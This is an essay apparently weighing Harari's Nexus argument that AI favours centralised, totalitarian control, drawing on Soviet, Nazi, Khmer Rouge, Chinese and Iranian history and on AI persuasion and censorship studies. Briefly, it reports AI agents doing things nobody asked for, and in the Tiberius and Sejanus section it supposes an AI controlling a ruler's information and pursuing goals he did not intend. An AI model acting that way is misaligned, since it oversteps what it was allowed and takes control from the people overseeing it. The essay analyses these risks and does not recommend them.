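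Mehmood and colleagues suggest that citizens and officials learned from radio which groups to fear, and that denunciations may have increased as a result. Khlevniuk's evidence makes an increase in denunciations doubtful for the Great Terror, because researchers found them in fewer than 0.5 per cent of the cases they studied in the Tomsk archive. Tomsk is only one region, but radio may have worked mainly by showing officials what Moscow expected. Two other results fit this explanation: radio's effect was greatest far from Moscow and Leningrad, and secret police officers in regions with strong reception were themselves more likely to be purged.

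Radio was less successful at shaping everyday life. For much of the period, wired sets carried a single station, which kept out foreign broadcasts. But according to a Reviews in History review of Lovell's later book, *Russia in the Microphone Age*, Soviet radio failed to achieve "the dream of a mediated national community". Censorship and poor receivers made it a smaller part of daily life than radio was in Britain. Mikkonen, in another review, notes that Lovell's evidence comes mainly from three large cities, and that people in Siberia and other remote areas depended on radio because newspapers arrived late.

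### Radio and denunciation in Nazi Germany

Harari's German example is the Coordination Act of 31 March 1933. In the passage of *Nexus* quoted on Douban, he writes that it required every organisation in the country, down to football clubs and choirs, to follow Nazi ideology by the end of April. In the Alpine village of Oberstdorf, an unelected Nazi council replaced the elected one, and about fifty clubs changed their boards and rules.

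Harari overstates what the law did. It reorganised state parliaments and local councils according to the results of the March election, but did not cover private clubs. Many clubs gave in to pressure from local Nazis or changed their rules before anyone ordered them to. Fear and eagerness to please can spread through a village without radio or telephones. Harari's own example, Oberstdorf's fishing society, fits this explanation better than his. It banned Jews on 6 April, though none of its 32 members was Jewish.

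Radio did not bring the Nazis to power either. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov, Petrova and colleagues, 2015) found that under the Weimar Republic, whose governments controlled political broadcasting, Nazi support grew more slowly in places with better access to radio. The Nazis still became the largest party in July 1932, with 37 per cent of the vote.

After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, his government took over the radio, and the earlier effect disappeared. This took one month, according to an earlier version of the study. Radio then helped the party recruit members, and later encouraged Germans to denounce Jews to the authorities. But propaganda worked best in places with a history of anti-Semitism and had the opposite effect where anti-Semitism had been weak.

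These findings support Harari's view that radio does not favour one kind of regime. The same transmitters helped defend a democracy and then helped a dictatorship, depending on who controlled them. But the findings also show that even a dictator with a monopoly on broadcasting could not persuade everyone.

Denunciations mattered because the Gestapo, the Nazi secret police, was small. In *The Gestapo and German Society* (1990), the historian Robert Gellately studied its records in Würzburg, where fewer than thirty officials covered a region of about 840,000 people. Of 175 cases about forbidden relationships or friendships with Jews, 57 per cent began with a report from a member of the public. Eric Johnson objected in *Nazi Terror* (1999) that the Gestapo was more active than this suggests, especially against Communists and Jews, whom it pursued with informers and brutal interrogations.

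Johnson's objection implies that the Gestapo depended less on volunteers, but not that it depended more on modern technology. Informers and interrogations are ancient methods, and a neighbour could denounce someone by letter or in person. Radio did make some Germans more willing to denounce others.

### Democratic Kampuchea

The Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia as Democratic Kampuchea from April 1975 to January 1979, controlled daily life more closely than Stalin did, with far less technology, which makes them a difficult case for Harari. They emptied the cities, abolished money and markets, closed schools and monasteries, and forced almost everyone to work in rural cooperatives. Local cadres decided where people lived and what work they did, and often whom they married. Most people eventually had to eat in communal kitchens, so officials could punish a family by withholding its food. Ben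 Kiernan estimates in *The Pol Pot Regime* (1996) that about 1.7 million people died, out of a population of nearly eight million.

Most villagers had no telephone and few had a radio. The cadres relied on armed guards, hunger and compulsory meetings at which people criticised themselves and each other. They made newcomers recount their life stories to find former soldiers and officials, and used children to spy on adults at night.

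Historians disagree about how much of this the leaders in Phnom Penh directed. Michael Vickery argued in *Cambodia 1975–1982* (1984) that conditions varied greatly between regions and that the leaders often had little control. Kiernan argued that they had a remarkable degree of control. If Vickery is right, local cadres, rather than a single national ruler, had almost total control over many Cambodians.

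Democratic Kampuchea does not refute Harari, because its leaders had a radio station and sent coded telegrams to the regional zones, though messengers carried most orders further down. Their main security prison also kept photographs and confessions of thousands of prisoners. The country had less than 1 per cent of the Soviet Union's territory, so messengers could have carried more of the orders than they could there.

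The case does show that the Khmer Rouge's complete control of villages did not come from technology. Modern communications were more useful for controlling distant officials, but even there they gave the regime no security. In 1978 Pol Pot, the Khmer Rouge leader, sent troops against his own officials in the Eastern Zone. Some survivors fled to Vietnam and returned with the army that overthrew him.

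## Does the argument carry over to AI?

Harari argues that AI differs from every earlier medium because it can make decisions and create new ideas by itself. He treats it as a new member of the information network, whereas newspapers and radio only linked people to one another. His claim that AI could favour totalitarianism over democracy also depends on the view that past centralised regimes failed because a single hub could not process all the information.

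*Nexus* also warns that bots that befriend voters could make democratic debate impossible, which would harm democracies even if dictators gained nothing. But it warns too that a dictator who relies on AI might come under its control.

In 2026, Harari restated his view of AI as a decision-maker. In the July interview *Yuval Noah Harari*, he said that a knife cannot decide whether to cut salad or murder someone, whereas an AI weapon on a drone could decide which building to hit. At a public event in London in October, he said that "AIs are agents, not tools", according to The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026). He added that humans were still in control, but that a less intelligent entity had never controlled a more intelligent one. The last claim is too strong, since kings have often ruled over ministers more intelligent than they were. It also fits badly with *Nexus*,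 which explains human power by large-scale cooperation rather than individual intelligence.

### Member or medium

Harari's main example of software acting as a member of a network is Facebook in Myanmar in the 2010s. In Sameer Bajaj's transcription, Harari cites an estimate that algorithms automatically played 53 per cent of the videos people watched there. Facebook's executives had set the algorithms to maximise user engagement, not to promote outrage, but outrage kept people watching. Harari compares the algorithms to the church fathers who recommended which texts Christians should read. The comparison is fair, because editors used to choose what went on the front page, and software now does much of that selection on social media.

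Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argue that it is a mistake to think of large models as agents. They describe a language model as a statistical summary of text that people wrote, much as a price summarises what buyers and sellers know. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers. On this view, AI belongs with print, markets and bureaucracies, which transformed societies without goals of their own. Farrell and colleagues accept that a future system could be an agent, but in March 2025 they thought existing ones were very far from it.

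Their description fits a chatbot answering a question better than it fits the systems of late 2026. Developers now give a model a goal and access to a computer, and the model may then write and run programs for hours without further instructions. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentator's newsletter, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which agents did things nobody had asked for. Harari defines intelligence as the ability to attain goals, and his argument requires only that AI take politically important steps that no person chose. The systems need not be conscious or have chosen their own goals.

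Farrell and colleagues' comparison still weakens Harari's claim that AI is entirely new, because markets also produce results that nobody chose. But an AI agent can take over a particular official's job, which a market cannot do. This may be the best form of Harari's argument, since Nero and the Qin could not afford enough officials and Stalin's rural police were thinly spread. Harari gives the example of Maryam, an Iranian woman whose scarf slipped while she was loading shopping into her car. She received a message ordering her not to use the car for fifteen days. He infers that such messages go out within seconds, too quickly for an official to review them.

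Governments may take a long time to reorganise around such systems. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to improve quickly but think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They also see a growing gap between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended ones. When they had agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

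Much of government involves choices with no objectively correct answer. *AI as Social Technology* (2026), by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, gives the example of American officials in the Second World War who had to balance military against civilian needs. But matching a face to a photograph is easy to check, so a state may be able to automate parts of its policing well before it can automate good administration. Organisational delays may also be shorter where citizens cannot refuse. China's Health Code, a phone app that controlled people's movements during the covid pandemic, spread to about 200 cities within weeks in early 2020.

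### Overload and secrecy in the Soviet Union

Harari's account of why centralised regimes failed relies heavily on the late Soviet Union. He writes that its elderly leaders "could not handle all the information streaming to Moscow", and that they allowed subordinates little initiative. His main example is the semiconductor industry. The first Soviet personal computer appeared in 1984, when Americans already had eleven million. But he explains this gap by quoting the historian Chris Miller, who says the Soviet industry was secretive, run from the top and directed towards military needs. More computing power in Moscow would not have fixed any of those problems.

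Soviet scientists tried to solve the overload with computers. From the early 1960s, Viktor Glushkov promoted a national network that would connect factories to planners in Moscow. Benjamin Peters argues in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016) that the project failed largely because ministries competed instead of cooperating.

In *Secret Leviathan*, the economic historian Mark Harrison describes how much information the Soviet state withheld from its own officials as well as from the public. Between 1930 and 1941 the central government and its main economic committee issued 32,415 decrees but published only 3,990. In 1948 the Finance Ministry, which needed the figures to prepare the national budget, asked the Interior Ministry to confirm how many prisoners and guards its labour camps had. The Interior Ministry refused because too many finance officials would see the numbers.

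Harrison argues that secrecy protected the Soviet regime but, taken this far, reduced the state's ability to govern. He does not present the state as weak, since its orders affected every citizen and it lasted seventy-four years.

Some of Harrison's evidence supports Harari. The KGB, the Soviet security police, had too few people to listen to a large number of calls, so the authorities delayed direct long-distance dialling for decades. In 1970 the average Soviet citizen made fewer than two long-distance calls, compared with 35 in the United States and 99 in Sweden. Software that transcribes and searches every call would remove the limit set by human listeners, so a modern dictatorship can let its citizens have telephones and still monitor them.

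The same software would not make people tell the truth. Harari retells a story about a party conference in Moscow province at which the audience applauded Stalin for eleven minutes because nobody dared to stop. The director of a paper factory finally sat down, and the secret police arrested him that night and he got ten years in the camps. Better equipment could have timed the applause more exactly, but the audience would still have been clapping out of fear rather than loyalty.

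Harari's other example is the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant on 26 April 1986. Some local officials asked to evacuate nearby towns at once, but their superiors refused and cut the telephone lines. Two days later, Swedish scientists more than 1,200 kilometres away noticed the radiation. At first, the plant's managers had also told Moscow that the reactor was intact. Automatic radiation sensors might have corrected the managers' report, but not the decision to keep the news from the public.

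### AI trained on censored data

Whether AI helps a dictatorship with this problem depends partly on the data it learns from. In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue that rulers may see AI as a way to learn what people want without elections or open debate, but that it is likely to mislead them. People harmed by a biased algorithm in a democracy can protest and have some chance of redress, whereas the leaders of a dictatorship may never find out about the bias.

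The political scientist Eddie Yang tested part of this argument with simulations of a censorship model. Chinese users avoid saying dangerous things online, so their posts contain few examples of what people might say in a crisis. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) reports that adding even a great deal more of this data barely improved the model, but adding data from an uncensored Western social media service improved it significantly.

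This is direct evidence against the general claim that AI gains from more data, because new data helps only if it contains something the old data lacks. But it also suggests that censors can get around the problem by learning from what Chinese speakers write abroad, so dictatorships may get some of their best training data from free countries.

Officials can also mislead AI systems. China's leaders long judged provincial officials partly by economic growth, and the officials learned to manipulate the figures. *AI as Social Technology* predicts that they will do the same if Beijing starts to assess them with reports written by language models, since their staff write many of the documents the reports would draw on. It leaves open whether the central government or the provinces would win.

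Harari could reply that sensors do not depend on what people choose to say. He imagines governments reading heart rates and brain activity while people watch the news. Such readings would be harder to fake than applause, but a racing heart might mean anger, fear or enthusiasm. Harari warns that a total surveillance system may form "a very distorted understanding of the world". That warning is hard to reconcile with his suggestion that AI makes it efficient to concentrate information and decisions in one place.

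### Surveillance and censorship in China

Facial recognition seems to have helped the Chinese state control protest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) compares local governments' purchases of the technology with records of unrest. Police bought more of it after protests. Good weather usually makes protests more likely, but it had less effect where police had already bought more facial recognition. Because the comparison uses weather, the result is less likely to merely reflect differences between quiet and restless places.

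In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) accept that AI is good at identifying people whom the police already suspect. They are much more doubtful that it can find unknown opponents in a large population. Suppose that one person in 10,000 is a genuine threat and a system is right 99 per cent of the time. Among a million people, it would catch 99 of the 100 threats but also flag 9,999 innocent people. If the police required stronger evidence, they would flag fewer innocent people but miss more of the real threats.

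Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that better AI cannot remove this trade-off. That is true, but the list would still cut the search from a million people to about ten thousand, and a more accurate system would cut it further. False alarms also matter less to a regime willing to punish the innocent. Stalin's police kept making arrests even though their lists were poor and wrongful convictions appear to have been more common where people could hear Soviet radio.

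China's Health Code is Anastasopoulos and Lian's main case. It gave each person a green, yellow or red status, and a red one could keep someone at home. In 2022, officials in Henan province turned the codes of bank depositors red to stop them travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. An official inquiry found that 1,317 people were affected, and the authorities punished five officials. The episode shows that a digital system can strengthen local officials as well as the centre, but it is weaker evidence about AI because the code relied largely on simple rules about where people had been and whom they had met.

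In November 2022, protests against covid restrictions broke out across China, and on 7 December the government lifted most of the rules. Anastasopoulos and Lian see this as a typical swing from too much control to too little. The economic cost and the spread of a more infectious variant probably mattered more than any fault in the software. The police also tracked down some of the protesters afterwards, a kind of task AI does well.

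AI also censors what Chinese users can learn. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek refused to answer 36 per cent of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent, while OpenAI's and Meta's models each refused fewer than 3 per cent. This censorship is cheap because the company builds it into the model once instead of paying people to delete each answer. But an official who relies on such a model for advice will have the same gaps in his knowledge as everyone else. *AI as Social Technology* notes that in Maoist China, exaggerated harvest figures led the state to take too much grain, and more than 30 million people starved.

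Iran, where Maryam received her message, is a less encouraging case for dictators. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that women kept defying the dress code despite the cameras. In January 2026 millions protested across all 31 provinces. Even with its surveillance, the regime had to shoot protesters to survive, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

### Tiberius and Sejanus

Harari uses a story from ancient Rome to warn dictators. The emperor Tiberius withdrew to the island of Capri and let Sejanus, the commander of his guard, control his communications with the outside world. In Sameer Bajaj's transcription, Harari concludes that Sejanus became the true centre of power and Tiberius "was reduced to a puppet". Tiberius escaped only by secretly winning over Macro, the head of Rome's night watch, who overthrew Sejanus. Macro later had Tiberius killed, though ancient writers disagree about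 how the emperor died.

Harari thinks a dictator who trusts an AI to filter all his information could end up in the same position. The dictator could set up an institution to supervise the AI, but that institution might limit his power too. Harari considers dictators the weakest point in humanity's defences because an AI would need to win over only one paranoid ruler.

*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine*, a working paper on how dictators make decisions, helps explain why a ruler might take the risk. In its model, repression makes losing power worse for a dictator, so he chooses loyal subordinates over competent ones and makes more mistakes. An AI adviser might seem to spare him this choice, because it could be competent without being a rival for power.

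Whether AI frees a ruler from the problem of loyalty depends on whether AI is an agent. If Harari is right that it is, the AI may pursue goals that the ruler did not intend. If Farrell and colleagues are right, the AI has no ambitions, but the engineers and security officials who run it do, and one of them could become the new Sejanus. In both cases, Tiberius's escape suggests that the ruler should keep a second source of information that the first cannot control, and democracies already have many such sources.

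### Bots, voters and safeguards

Harari fears for democracies because AI can produce friendship on a large scale. Radio could carry a leader's speech to millions, he writes, but it "could not befriend the listeners". A bot can talk to each voter for months, learn what sways that person and adjust its arguments, while the voter cannot persuade the bot. Harari thinks this could make large-scale public conversation extremely difficult.

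The largest experiment on AI persuasion supports part of this. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, then compared their opinions with those of a control group. Conversations changed opinions more than a written message did, and more than a third of the change remained a month later. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27 per cent more persuasive. The most persuasive methods led models to make more factual claims, but less accurate ones.

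Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one percentage point. This counts against Harari's idea that a bot gains its power by getting to know the voter, although a paid study of short conversations cannot show what months of friendship would do. Participants had also agreed to talk about politics, which many voters would avoid.

In a smaller study of real candidates, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk to a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. Effects on opposition voters in Canada and Poland were around 10 points. These are large effects for a single conversation, but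 rival parties can all use such models, so the effects may partly cancel out.

Harari wants democracies to ban bots that pretend to be human. He borrows an argument from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who compared such bots to counterfeit money, which states outlaw because it destroys trust in real money. A ban would help people know whether they are arguing with a human, but it would not prevent the persuasion that Lin and colleagues measured, because their participants knew they were talking to an AI.

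Harari also wants human institutions to vet the principles by which algorithms promote or silence voices in public debate, and expert bodies to audit other important algorithms. He proposes four rules for surveillance. Those who collect information about people should use it to help those people, and no government or company should hold all of it in one place. If the state watches citizens more closely, citizens must be able to watch the state and companies more closely too. Surveillance systems must also leave people room to change and to rest. Harari accepts that separate databases make police and doctors less efficient, but he thinks some inefficiency protects democracy.

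### Corporate control

The historian Jill Lepore sees the danger in companies rather than governments. Tech Times UK's *AI Could Leave Humans With Less Control* (2026) summarises a podcast interview about her book *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*. Lepore argues that an "artificial state" is gradually replacing democratic government, as machines under corporate control make more of the decisions that citizens and their representatives used to make. Companies already filter much of what voters learn about elections. She denies that the change is inevitable, and blames technology leaders who tell the public that regulation prevents progress.

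Lepore's argument exposes a gap in Harari's comparison of regimes. A country could keep its elections and courts while a few companies controlled the systems that people use to get news and officials use to make decisions. Its information would then flow to a hub that voters could not remove, even though the country would not be a dictatorship in Harari's sense. Harari sees this risk, since his rule against concentrating information also applies to companies, but he usually asks whether AI will help democratic or totalitarian governments.

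Lepore goes too far in saying that the people do not want AI at all. She reports in the same article that people increasingly ask ChatGPT for political advice, which they do by choice. Her distinction between corporate and state control is also less useful in China, where Alibaba and other companies helped run the Health Code and must file details of their recommendation algorithms with the government.
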